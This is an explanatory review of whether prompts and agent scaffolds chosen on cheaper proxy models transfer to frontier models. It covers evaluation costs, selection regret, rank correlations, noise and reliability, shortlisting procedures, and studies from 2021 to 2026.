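# Do the best prompts and scaffolds on small models stay best on frontier models?

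## What is being ranked, and why a cheaper model stands in

Choosing by proxy means comparing many prompts or agent scaffolds on a small or cheap model, then using the winner with a larger or more expensive one. How well a language model does a task depends partly on how the request is worded, which tools the model can use, and how many attempts it gets. People who build products on frontier models, the most capable models of the day, want the setup that works best. So do people who test whether those models are dangerous, because a poor setup can make a model look weaker than it is. Trying every setup on the frontier model is expensive, so a cheaper model is the obvious stand-in. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the cheap model's winner still helps on the expensive one, and whether it is still the best choice there.

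### Prompts, scaffolds and elicitation

A prompt is the text that a model receives before or with a task. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists its usual parts as an instruction, worked examples, a required output format and sometimes a role for the model to play. One of the survey's illustrations is classifying tweets. An instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by the tweet, is a complete prompt. Another prompt for the same task might start with three classified tweets as examples, or ask for a one-word answer. People usually compare prompt templates, which are fixed wording with a gap for each new tweet.

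A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can issue a command, read the result and choose the next step. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent measures the two working together. To compare the models themselves, the maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair jobs from real software projects, run every model with mini-SWE-agent, a very plain scaffold that offers little more than a command line and a simple loop.

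Other scaffolds impose more structure. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares two of them with a plain loop on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web searches and file reading. In one, the model acts first as a planner that writes a short list of steps, then as an actor that carries them out with tools, then as a rater that accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In the other, the model writes a whole plan without access to tools, and an executor then receives that plan in a fresh prompt. These role instructions are themselves prompts, so prompts and scaffolds overlap.

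Many papers use "harness" where others use "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the layer that calls the model and determines when to stop, and "scaffold" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from. Below, "scaffold" covers both. A configuration is a specific choice of prompt, scaffold and settings such as a step limit.

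Elicitation means finding the configuration in which a model shows the most of what it can do. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 calculation questions correctly when it must reply at once, and 55 when it may write and run short Python programs. The tester has elicited more from the same model in the second case. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists such tools among the standard techniques, along with better prompts, scaffolds, and drawing several answers and keeping the best. The institute worries about underestimating what models can do. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do serious harm (in cyber attack or biology, for example), a score of 30 would understate what a skilled and malicious user could get out of the same model.

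### What it costs to try everything

Five ways of planning, three sets of tools and two rules for when to stop already make 30 scaffolds. Each scaffold has to attempt enough tasks for a meaningful comparison, say 100. Because a model's output varies between runs, testers also run each task several times, say five. That makes 30 × 100 × 5 = 15,000 runs.

Published costs give a rough idea of the price of a run. SWE-bench (2025) gave $18 as the cost of reproducing its results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which is just under 4 cents a task over the 500 tasks in the benchmark's human-checked version. For a frontier model, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at $1.29 a task in September 2026, also with mini-SWE-agent. The assumed costs in the table are 4 cents and $1.30 a task.

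| | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price of one run | $0.04 | $1.30 |
| One scaffold (500 runs) | $20 | $650 |
| All 30 scaffolds (15,000 runs) | $600 | $19,500 |

The frontier column could easily be much higher. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected records showing that a single SWE-bench task cost from $0.08 to $32.00, depending on the model and the scaffold, with a median of $3.26. At the median price, the 15,000 runs would cost $48,900. A flat price per run is also a simplification, because a scaffold that takes more steps uses more text and costs more with any model.

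Costs this high limit what evaluators measure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a public effort to test agents under standard conditions, and reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That budget covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark and, as Ndzomga notes, one run for each pairing of scaffold and model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs for each would cost roughly $320,000. The leaderboard has since grown to 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a statistical analysis of its records, finds that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing, and attributes the gaps to cost.

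### The proxy procedure, and what "small" can mean

The cheap way round the problem has four steps:

1. Fix a list of configurations and a set of tasks.
2. Run every configuration on the proxy model, the smaller or cheaper one, and average its scores over tasks and repeats.
3. Take the configuration with the highest average.
4. Run it, unchanged, on the target model, the one for which the choice matters.

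At the prices above, step 2 costs $600 and step 4 costs $650. The default configuration should also run on the target, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether the winner helped. That adds another $650 and brings the total to $1,900, about a tenth of the $19,500 for the full comparison.

An evaluator can also let a program write the candidates. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) start from a simple prompt and improve it with an automatic search. A cheap model answers the test questions under each candidate prompt, and a strong model reads the record of those attempts and proposes edits. They then use the final prompt unchanged on a more expensive model. The cheap model therefore affects which candidates are written as well as which one is chosen, because the edits respond to its mistakes.

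In this literature, a "small" model can be one with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a lower price, or an older generation than the target. Price often substitutes for parameter count because companies seldom publish the counts for their commercial models. The proxy may come from the same family as the target, as Claude Haiku does for Claude Opus, or from a different company. A model can be small in one sense but not in others. An old flagship from another company, for example, may be large and expensive, and a worse guide than a small model from the target's own family, which has probably gone through similar training.

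A single study can include several kinds of gap between models. Oved and colleagues rank models by price and state that this is not a ranking of measured capability. One of their price rankings runs from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.6 Luna, so price and generation change together. In another, an OpenAI model answers during the prompt search and Claude models receive the finished prompt. In a third, the most expensive model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked above the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also run Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on their own organisation's machines. A result from any one of these pairings is evidence about that kind of gap and may not hold for the others.

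### Still helpful, or still the best

An invented example shows how the two questions differ. Prompt A is the default, B and C are alternatives, and each number is the percentage of tasks solved.

| Prompt | Score on proxy | Score on target | Rise from proxy to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (default) | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 48 | 82 | 34 |
| C | 52 | 78 | 26 |

An evaluator who relies on the proxy picks C. On the target, C beats the default by 8 points, 78 to 70. This is gain transfer, which means that a configuration chosen on the proxy beats the default configuration on the target. But B would have scored 82. Rank transfer requires the proxy and the target to put the configurations in the same order, and here it fails at the top of the list, where it matters most.

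Selection regret measures this loss as the target's score with its best available configuration minus its score with the one the proxy chose, here 82 − 78 = 4 points. Regret can stay the same while the gain over the default changes. If the default had scored 80 on the target instead of 70, choosing C would have lowered the target's score by 2 points, and the regret would still be 4. A study that reports only the improvement over the default therefore leaves the regret unknown.

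Oved and colleagues use a similar term, "target regret", for a different quantity. It is the target's score with the prompt found by searching on the target, minus its score with the prompt found by searching on the cheap model. This difference can be negative, because the search on the target may miss a better prompt that the search on the cheap model finds. If scores are exact, selection regret over a fixed list is always zero or more, because it compares the chosen item with the best one on the list.

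The last column of the table shows why the order changed. The target scores 30 points higher than the proxy on average. If every prompt had gained exactly 30 points, the order would have stayed the same, but B gained 34 and C only 26. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the part of a score that depends on the pairing of a configuration with a model and not on either alone. An interaction does not always change the order. If B had gained 32 and C 29, they would have scored 80 and 81, and C would have stayed ahead.

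A proxy can also fail because the prompts' scores are too close to rank. If A, B and C all solved 1 or 2 per cent of the tasks on the proxy, their scores would be at a floor. If they all solved 98 or 99 per cent, their scores would be at a ceiling. Both can happen on the target too, but at a ceiling there, regret is small whichever prompt the evaluator chooses, because every prompt solves almost all the tasks.

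For longer lists, researchers often summarise the agreement between two orderings with a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, -1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means they have little relation. Kendall's tau, one common version, is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. In the example, the models agree that B and C each beat A but disagree about the order of B and C, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. Ndzomga notes that a tau of 0.80 means 90 per cent of pairs are in the right order. Spearman's rho, the other common version, compares positions in the list and gives more weight to large displacements, and in the example it is 0.5.

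Tau and rho don't measure regret. If B had scored 95 on the target, both would be the same, but the regret would be 17 points. In a list of 30, swapping the two worst configurations lowers the correlation as much as swapping the two best, but it doesn't change the regret.

### What each kind of study can observe

The most direct evidence on rank transfer comes from studies that run one fixed set of prompts on several models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), for example, tests 58 prompts on six models. Every prompt has a score on every model, so a reader with the full grid can take any model as proxy and any other as target and calculate the gain, the rank correlation and the regret. The weakness of this design is that the candidate prompts may be mild rewordings of one another, without the strong, specialised prompts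 a developer would have after weeks of work.

Studies of optimised prompts have such candidates too, but usually observe less about them. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), seven models each supply their best prompt for solving chess puzzles, and the other models then run it on 559 puzzles. This grid shows whether a prompt made for one model helps another, and how it compares with the prompt the second model supplied. It does not show how the candidates that lost on the source model would have done elsewhere, though one of them might have been the right choice for the target. A search like Oved and colleagues' adds a comparison with a full search on the target, which shows whether the cheap search was good enough, but not which available prompt was best.

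Scaffolds cost more to run, and the grids are smaller. Starace crossed three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, for a planned 6,255 runs. This design can directly measure the interaction between scaffold and model. But three scaffolds have only six possible orders, and two models with unrelated rankings would still share a winner one time in three. Leaderboards include more scaffolds but lack some scaffold-model combinations. The gaps are probably not random, since people choose which combinations to pay for.

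Automated search can produce scaffolds as well as prompts. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold while running on Qwen3.6, then tests the resulting scaffold, unchanged, on two versions of DeepSeek-V4. This kind of test can show gain transfer. Observing rank transfer would also require running the rejected scaffolds on the new models, an expense the search was meant to avoid.

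Evaluators of dangerous capabilities produce protocols and test reports as well as experiments. These documents show which models the testers used to tune their prompts and scaffolds, and sometimes why. The harmful tasks can be too hard for a small model to score above the floor.

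## What choosing by proxy can be worth

An evaluator can estimate the average value of choosing by proxy before running anything on the target model. The estimate depends on how closely the candidates' results on the two models agree, how noisy the proxy's scores are, how much the candidates differ on the target, and how many candidates there are.

### The parts of a score

Statisticians split a score into five parts:

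score = overall mean + configuration effect + model effect + interaction + noise

The configuration effect is how far a prompt or scaffold scores above or below the others, averaged over models. The model effect is how far a model scores above or below other models, averaged over configurations. The interaction is the part of a score specific to one pairing of configuration and model. Noise is the part that would change if the evaluator repeated the test with different questions or sampled the model's answers again.

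The scores of the invented prompts A, B and C contain no noise, so they split exactly into an overall mean, a model effect, a configuration effect and an interaction. The overall mean is 61.7, with the target 15 points above it and the proxy 15 below. B and C both average 65 over the two models, so each has a configuration effect of 3.3. They differ only in the interaction, which gives B 2 extra points on the target and takes 2 away on the proxy, and does the reverse for C. B's 82 on the target is therefore 61.7 + 3.3 + 15 + 2.

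Suppose the interactions are independent of the configuration effects and of each other, and the candidates' true scores are equally spread out on both models. The correlation between true scores on the two models is then the variance of the configuration effects divided by that variance plus the variance of the interactions. At a correlation of 0.5, a candidate's general quality and its fit with a particular model contribute equally to the variation in true scores on that model.

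Testing on more questions reduces the noise but not the interaction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for language-model tests in general. Averaging over more questions or repeated runs reduces the error from those sources, but only averaging over more models reduces the error from the choice of model. Repeated runs also matter because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a study that runs each combination once cannot separate the finest interaction in its score model from random variation.

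### From a lead on the proxy to a gain on the target

Suppose the true scores and the noise both have normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and the noise is independent across candidates. The gain then follows in three steps, where "spread" means standard deviation.

1. The winner's measured score on the proxy exceeds the average candidate's by the measured spread times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum grows slowly: 1.54 for 10 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.
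2. Some of that lead is luck. The real share, on average, is the reliability of the scores, which is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the measured ones. Multiplying by the reliability gives the winner's true lead on the proxy.
3. Some of the true lead comes from a good fit with the proxy alone. Multiplying by the true correlation between the models, and rescaling to the spread on the target, gives the lead on the target.

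The true spread on the proxy is the measured spread times the square root of the reliability, so the steps combine into one formula:

expected gain = true correlation × √(proxy reliability) × true spread on the target × expected maximum

Breeders have long used this calculation, which they call "correlated response". *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* uses it to predict how selecting cattle on one trait would change another. *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* is a closer parallel, because it covers selecting wheat in one set of growing conditions for use in another. When the candidate lists are equally long, the wheat study's formula compares indirect with direct selection by multiplying the correlation by the square root of the ratio between the two reliabilities. Indirect selection is better if the result is above 1.

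The normal assumption holds up fairly well for prompts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, then compared the winning rewrite's lead over its rivals in the scores used to select it with its lead on 600 questions kept out of the selection. Across nine settings, the normal model's prediction of the ratio between the two leads was off by 0.064 on average. The important exception was where a few rewrites had failed catastrophically, which made the prediction too optimistic.

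An extreme case shows why. Suppose 18 of 20 prompts are equally good and the other two break the answer format, losing 12 points each. The spread is 3.6 points, so the formula gives a gain of 6.7 points from a perfect choice, but the best prompt beats the average by only 1.2. A list that mixes prompts for step-by-step reasoning with prompts for a bare answer can produce similarly clustered scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* excludes such mixtures from its analysis by requiring all variants of a prompt to keep the same answer format and level of reasoning.

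The formula measures the gain over the average candidate, but most evaluators care about the gain over the default. These gains can differ widely. Hu and Tang found that, after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of new rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If the default is 3 points better than the average candidate, a calculated gain of 3.2 points is a gain of only 0.2 points over the default.

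### Twenty prompts on a fixed budget

An evaluator has 20 prompts whose true scores have a spread of 4 points on both the proxy and the target model. Accuracy is near 50 per cent, and the true scores on the two models have a correlation of 0.5. A run on the proxy costs a twentieth as much as a run on the target.

With 400 questions per prompt on the proxy, the noise in each score is 50/√400 = 2.5 points. The reliability is 4²/(4² + 2.5²) = 0.72, and its square root is 0.85. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.85 × 4 × 1.87, or about 3.2 points. The winner's measured lead on the proxy is 8.8 points, of which 6.3 reflect a real advantage on the proxy and 3.2 carry over to the target.

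The same money buys 20 questions per prompt on the target. Testing the target itself makes the correlation 1, but the noise is 11.2 points and the reliability is only 0.11, so the expected gain is about 2.5 points. The proxy is therefore the better use of the money if the true correlation exceeds about 0.40. A perfect choice would gain 7.5 points, so the proxy's winner has an expected selection regret of 4.3 points.

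The balance shifts as the budget grows:

| Questions per prompt: target, or proxy for the same money | Gain from testing on the target | Gain from testing on the proxy | Correlation at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 100 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| 20 or 400 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| 100 or 2,000 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| 400 or 8,000 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.86 |

Extra proxy questions soon stop helping. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would gain only 3.7 points, half the gain from a perfect choice. Extra target questions keep helping for much longer, so a proxy is most useful to someone who can run few or no questions on the target. In practice, proxy questions may run out first, since few benchmarks contain 2,000 tasks and repeated runs of the same task remove only part of the noise.

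Using several proxies is a better way to spend the surplus. Two equally cheap proxies with 200 questions each would raise the expected gain from 3.2 to 3.5 points, and four with 100 each would raise it to 3.7, because averaging over models reduces the effect of the interactions. These figures assume the interactions are independent across models. Models from the same company probably share many of theirs, which makes them less useful as a group, although any they also share with the target would help.

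Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same trade-off when searching for training settings under a limited time budget. They reached 88.17 per cent accuracy when they tried settings on a small model from the target model's family, and 86.88 per cent without the small model. This is a single comparison about training rather than prompts, but it shows that trials on a small model can be worthwhile because they need less compute, even if the small model is an imperfect substitute for the target.

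### Using the same questions for every prompt

The example assumes that each prompt gets its own random questions, but most evaluators give every prompt the same ones, which changes the calculation. A hard set of questions then lowers every prompt's score, and this shared error cancels when the evaluator compares the prompts. As Hu and Tang explain, only the questions on which two prompts get different results add noise to the comparison.

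If two prompts are tested on the same questions and disagree on 20 per cent of them, the variance of the noise in the comparison is two fifths of what it would be with separate questions. This helps the noisier test more. In the worked example, the gain from 20 target questions rises from 2.5 to 3.7 points, while the gain from 400 proxy questions rises only from 3.2 to 3.5. The correlation the proxy needs to match the direct test rises from about 0.40 to 0.53, so at a correlation of 0.5 the direct test is now narrowly better.

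*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared the two designs for eight configurations of one Qwen model, either giving all eight the same 64 questions or giving each its own 8. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, the regret was 0.44 points with shared questions and 2.54 with separate ones. On two of the other three language benchmarks, regret was slightly lower with separate questions. Both designs use 64 questions in total, so the shared design makes eight times as many model calls. The comparison is most relevant when questions are scarcer than model calls, for instance because experts have to write them.

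The designs differed more in how much they inflated the winning score. On MMLU-Pro, the winner's measured score exceeded the best configuration's true score by 3.09 points with shared questions and by 18.87 with separate ones. Reporting the winning score from the selection test will therefore overstate performance, sometimes greatly, even on the same model.

### What noise does to a measured correlation

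The correlation in the gain formula is the one between true scores, and an evaluator only sees noisy scores. Noise lowers the correlation that a study observes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(proxy reliability × target reliability)

In the worked example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.36 if both models answered 400 questions per prompt. If the target answered only 20, it would appear as 0.14, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the models had nothing in common. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true one. The wheat study makes the same correction to compare growing conditions.

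The correction assumes that the errors on the two models are unrelated. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, a study of a perennial grass, gives the full formula, which includes a second term for errors shared by the two measurements, then drops that term by assuming there are no shared errors. That assumption is doubtful if the proxy and the target answer the same questions, because a prompt that happens to suit the sampled questions may look good on both models. This raises the observed correlation, and the usual correction would raise it further.

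An evaluator can find the reliability by repeating the test on one model with fresh questions. The model's true correlation with itself is 1, so the correlation between repeats estimates the reliability directly. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, using 20 hand-written prompts, three small open models and two benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). They drew five random samples of questions at each sample size, ranked the prompts on each sample, and compared all ten pairs of rankings. The models always gave their most likely answer, so the differences between rankings came from the choice of questions.

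| Model and benchmark | Spearman correlation, 50 questions | Spearman correlation, 200 questions | Pairs that agree on the top prompt, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.91 | 20% |
| Phi, MMLU | 0.48 | 0.82 | 30% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.56 | 0.86 | 10% |

Du and colleagues describe MMLU as the steadier benchmark, but their figures support this only for Qwen. In all six rows, two samples of 200 questions rank the 20 prompts in orders that agree moderately to very well, yet the same prompt comes first in both samples at most three times in ten. Because these are repeats on one model, they give the baseline for any comparison between two models. If a proxy and a target disagree about the best prompt, the cause may have nothing to do with the models' size or family.

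Adding questions raises reliability at a predictable rate. A standard formula from test theory predicts the reliability of a longer test from that of a shorter one. Mistral's reliability on MMLU is 0.28 with 50 questions. From that, the formula predicts 0.61 with 200 questions, where the measured value is 0.60, and about 0.86 with 800.

Disagreement about which prompt is best may matter little, because the top choice changes mainly among prompts with similar average scores. Du and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from the scores of prompts that varied between samples. For Qwen on GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy on a held-out sample from 22.8 to 31.2 per cent with 50 questions and lowered it from 29.4 to 27.4 per cent with 100. Those accuracies varied by 8 to 13 points between samples, so five samples are too few to tell whether the penalty helps.

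### High correlations and poor choices

A measure from research on training data is closer to the evaluator's problem. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies teams that train small models on competing datasets to choose one for a large model. Its "top-k decision regret" assumes that the team tests the proxy's k best candidates on the target and keeps the best one. The regret is the difference in target score between the best of all the candidates and the best on that shortlist. For prompts A, B and C, the top-1 regret is the 4 points already calculated, and the top-2 regret is zero because the shortlist includes B.

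Researchers ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those of larger models tuned separately for each dataset. With the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), the Spearman correlation was below 0.75 for all three small models, and with a much lower rate it was above 0.92. The lower rate also reduced regret for short lists. So how a team runs its proxy can matter a great deal, even when its size stays the same.

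In that study, correlation and regret improved together, but one can improve while the other gets worse. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 64 training settings for image classifiers that would face a new type of image, using known results for all 64 on eight target tasks. A score that averaged accuracy over image types left out of training had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.824 with target performance, and its choices had a mean regret of 2.06 points. A variant that penalised uneven accuracy had a lower correlation, 0.747, but also a lower regret, 1.16. Ordinary validation on familiar images had the highest correlation, 0.874, and the lowest regret, 0.94. Ranking the three methods by correlation would therefore identify the best one but put the other two in the wrong order.

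Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, found the same conflict among methods for choosing one of 43 vision-language models (models that handle pictures and text) for a new task. They compared six methods in pairs on 22 tasks. In 25.7 per cent of the comparisons, the method that identified more of the true top five models picked the worse model, which scored an average of 3.32 points below the other method's pick. When they judged the methods by Kendall's tau within the top five instead, the higher-scoring method picked the worse model in 43.1 per cent of comparisons, so it was not much better than tossing a coin.

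Most pairs of candidates in a long list include at least one that nobody would choose. A proxy that separates out the bad candidates ranks most of those pairs correctly and has a high correlation, even if it ranks the best candidates almost randomly.

### Shortlisting on the proxy and deciding on the target

A proxy that identifies the bad candidates but not the best one is still useful for making a shortlist. In the worked example, the evaluator could spend half the money on 200 proxy questions per prompt, keep the top five prompts, and spend the other half on 40 target questions for each. The table gives approximate gains in points for the same total cost, again with separate questions for each prompt.

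| True correlation | Proxy only | Target only | Shortlist, then target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The mixed procedure is best at correlations of 0.2 and 0.5. It does 0.4 points worse than testing on the target alone when the proxy is worthless, and 0.6 points worse than relying on the proxy alone when the proxy is excellent. An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation therefore risks much less with the mixed procedure than with either method alone. The split and the shortlist size are arbitrary, and better ones may exist. The table also shows why top-k regret somewhat understates the loss, because it assumes that the second stage always finds the best prompt on the shortlist, and 40 questions often aren't enough to do that.

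The length of the shortlist can depend on the scores. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) uses a small model to decide how to divide an annotation budget between two kinds of training. The procedure keeps every split within a set tolerance of the small model's best result, then picks one from that range. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the chosen split was also within tolerance on the larger model in 94.3 per cent of cases. Neighbouring splits presumably perform alike, so one from the middle of the range can be a safe choice. Prompts have no such order, so the tolerance can only help in choosing which ones to test again.

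Evaluators can also narrow the field in stages on the target itself. Successive halving runs every candidate on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones, and uses the freed budget to test the rest on more tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested this method on records of software agents, with a limit on the chosen agent's running cost. At a quarter of the full evaluation budget on SWE-bench, it picked the best agent within the cost limit in only 60.5 per cent of cases, but the mean regret was 1.4 points. A quarter of the budget is still a lot for a frontier model, and a proxy could replace the target in the first round, which has the most candidates.

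The second stage has to add evidence about the target. Zaveri's main experiment kept the 16 best of 64 settings by ordinary validation and re-ranked them with a different proxy score. On 14 new target tasks, re-ranking won five times and lost nine, with an average difference of 0.1 points. It lost all six times it chose a setting that validation had ranked ninth or lower. Zaveri noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is tentative evidence that a long shortlist can hurt when the score used for the final choice is weak.

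The evaluator also needs new questions to report how much the winner gained. In Hu and Tang's experiments, when instructions were selected repeatedly on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

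### How large a pilot has to be

Measuring the correlation between the two models' scores on a few configurations gives little evidence of whether the proxy can be trusted. With 10 configurations and an observed correlation of 0.6, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval from about -0.05 to 0.89, so the proxy could be useless or excellent.

| Configurations in the pilot | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.6 |
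|---|---|
| 10 | -0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 56 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

The evaluator would need about 56 configurations for the confidence interval on the correlation to lie entirely above 0.40, the value at which the proxy becomes worth using in the worked example. Testing each configuration on even 20 target questions would take 1,120 runs, nearly three times as many as the evaluator had for the whole choice. With only 20 questions per configuration, noise would also reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to an observed 0.17.

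A pilot of that size makes sense only for someone who will choose many times between similar candidates for the same pair of models and is willing to assume that the correlation stays the same as tasks and candidates change. Other evaluators have to take a correlation from studies that score fixed prompts on many models, or use a shortlist, which depends less on the correlation.

Checking only for gain transfer takes two configurations, the proxy's winner and the default, but many questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives a formula for the smallest difference a test can detect between two systems on the same items. If the two prompts disagree on 20 per cent of questions, a 500-question test can detect a difference of about 3.9 points. The expected gain in the worked example was smaller, at 3.2 points, and held only if the default was an average prompt. Detecting a 3.2-point difference takes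 about 750 questions for each prompt, or 1,500 target runs.

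## Fixed sets of prompts scored on many models

The first studies to run the same prompts on several language models date from 2021 and 2022, and their results conflict. Some found that largely the same prompts worked well on each model, while others found hardly any agreement between models. Those models are obsolete, but studies of newer ones conflict in the same way.

### Results from 2021 and 2022

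*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested nine models on LAMA, a benchmark of facts such as Dante's birthplace. The models ranged from a cut-down GPT-2 (82 million parameters) to the largest GPT-3 (175 billion). For each of 41 kinds of fact, the researchers had about 12 differently worded prompts. They chose a prompt for one model, used it with another, and scored the result on a scale from 0, for the second model's average prompt, to 100, for its best. The distance from 100 is therefore the selection regret as a percentage of the gap between the average and best prompts.

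Prompts chosen by their accuracy on the full test transferred reasonably well between models of similar size. Those chosen with only five labelled examples transferred less well. Much of that loss probably came from poor choices, since choosing with five examples found the best prompt for the largest GPT-3 only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for choosing at random.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2021) found stronger agreement. They wrote 23 prompts for each of three classification tasks, in four very different groups. One group added only a blank for the model to fill in, another added punctuation, a third added up to about three words, and a fourth set out a full question with a space for the answer. They tested small and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The Spearman correlation between models was at least 0.7 in all but one case,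 and the groups nearly always ranked in the same order, with the bare blank worst and the full question best. But they trained each model on 10 or 100 examples in each prompt's format before testing it, so the scores reflect both how well a model learns from a prompt and how well it responds to one.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) changed only the order of four worked examples, testing all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. The Spearman correlation between the orders' scores on GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters and on GPT-3 with 175 billion was 0.05. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy on a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters but 51.6 per cent, close to guessing, on one with 0.8 billion. Most of the bad orders failed because the model gave nearly every text the same label.

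Even with a correlation of only 0.05, using the small model to choose a prompt order may have lost little accuracy on the large one. The comparison used a sentiment task on which the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so almost any order would have done. The 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 78.0 with a standard deviation of 10.7. On another task, Subj, the largest model's standard deviation was 7.3 points, so a bad choice could have lowered accuracy substantially.

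The ranking of ordinary prompting and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, reversed with scale. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that chain of thought did not help small models and that the largest models gained most from it. An evaluator who compared the two on a small model would have kept ordinary prompting, and the regret on the large model would have been the entire gain from chain of thought.

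### Near-identical wordings

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts in sets that vary one feature of language at a time. For example, a prompt might ask "Can you find this movie review positive?" or "Must you find this movie review positive?" They ran each prompt on 500 items from each dataset for its task. When they moved one model's best prompt to another model, accuracy on movie reviews often fell by more than 20 points. Some of that drop may reflect a weaker second model, so it doesn't measure regret.

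*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reports similar findings from two studies of prompt formats. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format performed on one model correlated only weakly with how well it performed on another. Voronov and colleagues found that the best templates did not transfer between models, even within a family.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how much seven models agree on which wordings of a request work best. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request, which gave 11 versions with the same meaning. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's responses by comparing them with GPT-4 Turbo's own. For each request, Cao and colleagues ranked the 11 versions by each model's results and calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings.

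To calculate W, add up the ranks that each prompt receives from all the models. If the models agree, some prompts have very low totals and others very high ones. If the models disagree, the totals are close together. W is the spread of the totals divided by the largest spread possible:

W = 12S / (k²(n³ − n))

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of prompts, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W runs from 0 to 1. Unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0 but a W of about 1/k. With two models, that is about 0.5, and only exactly opposite rankings give 0. A W of 0.4 is therefore modest agreement among seven models but slight disagreement between two.

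Without ties, W converts exactly into the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of models:

average Spearman = (kW − 1) / (k − 1)

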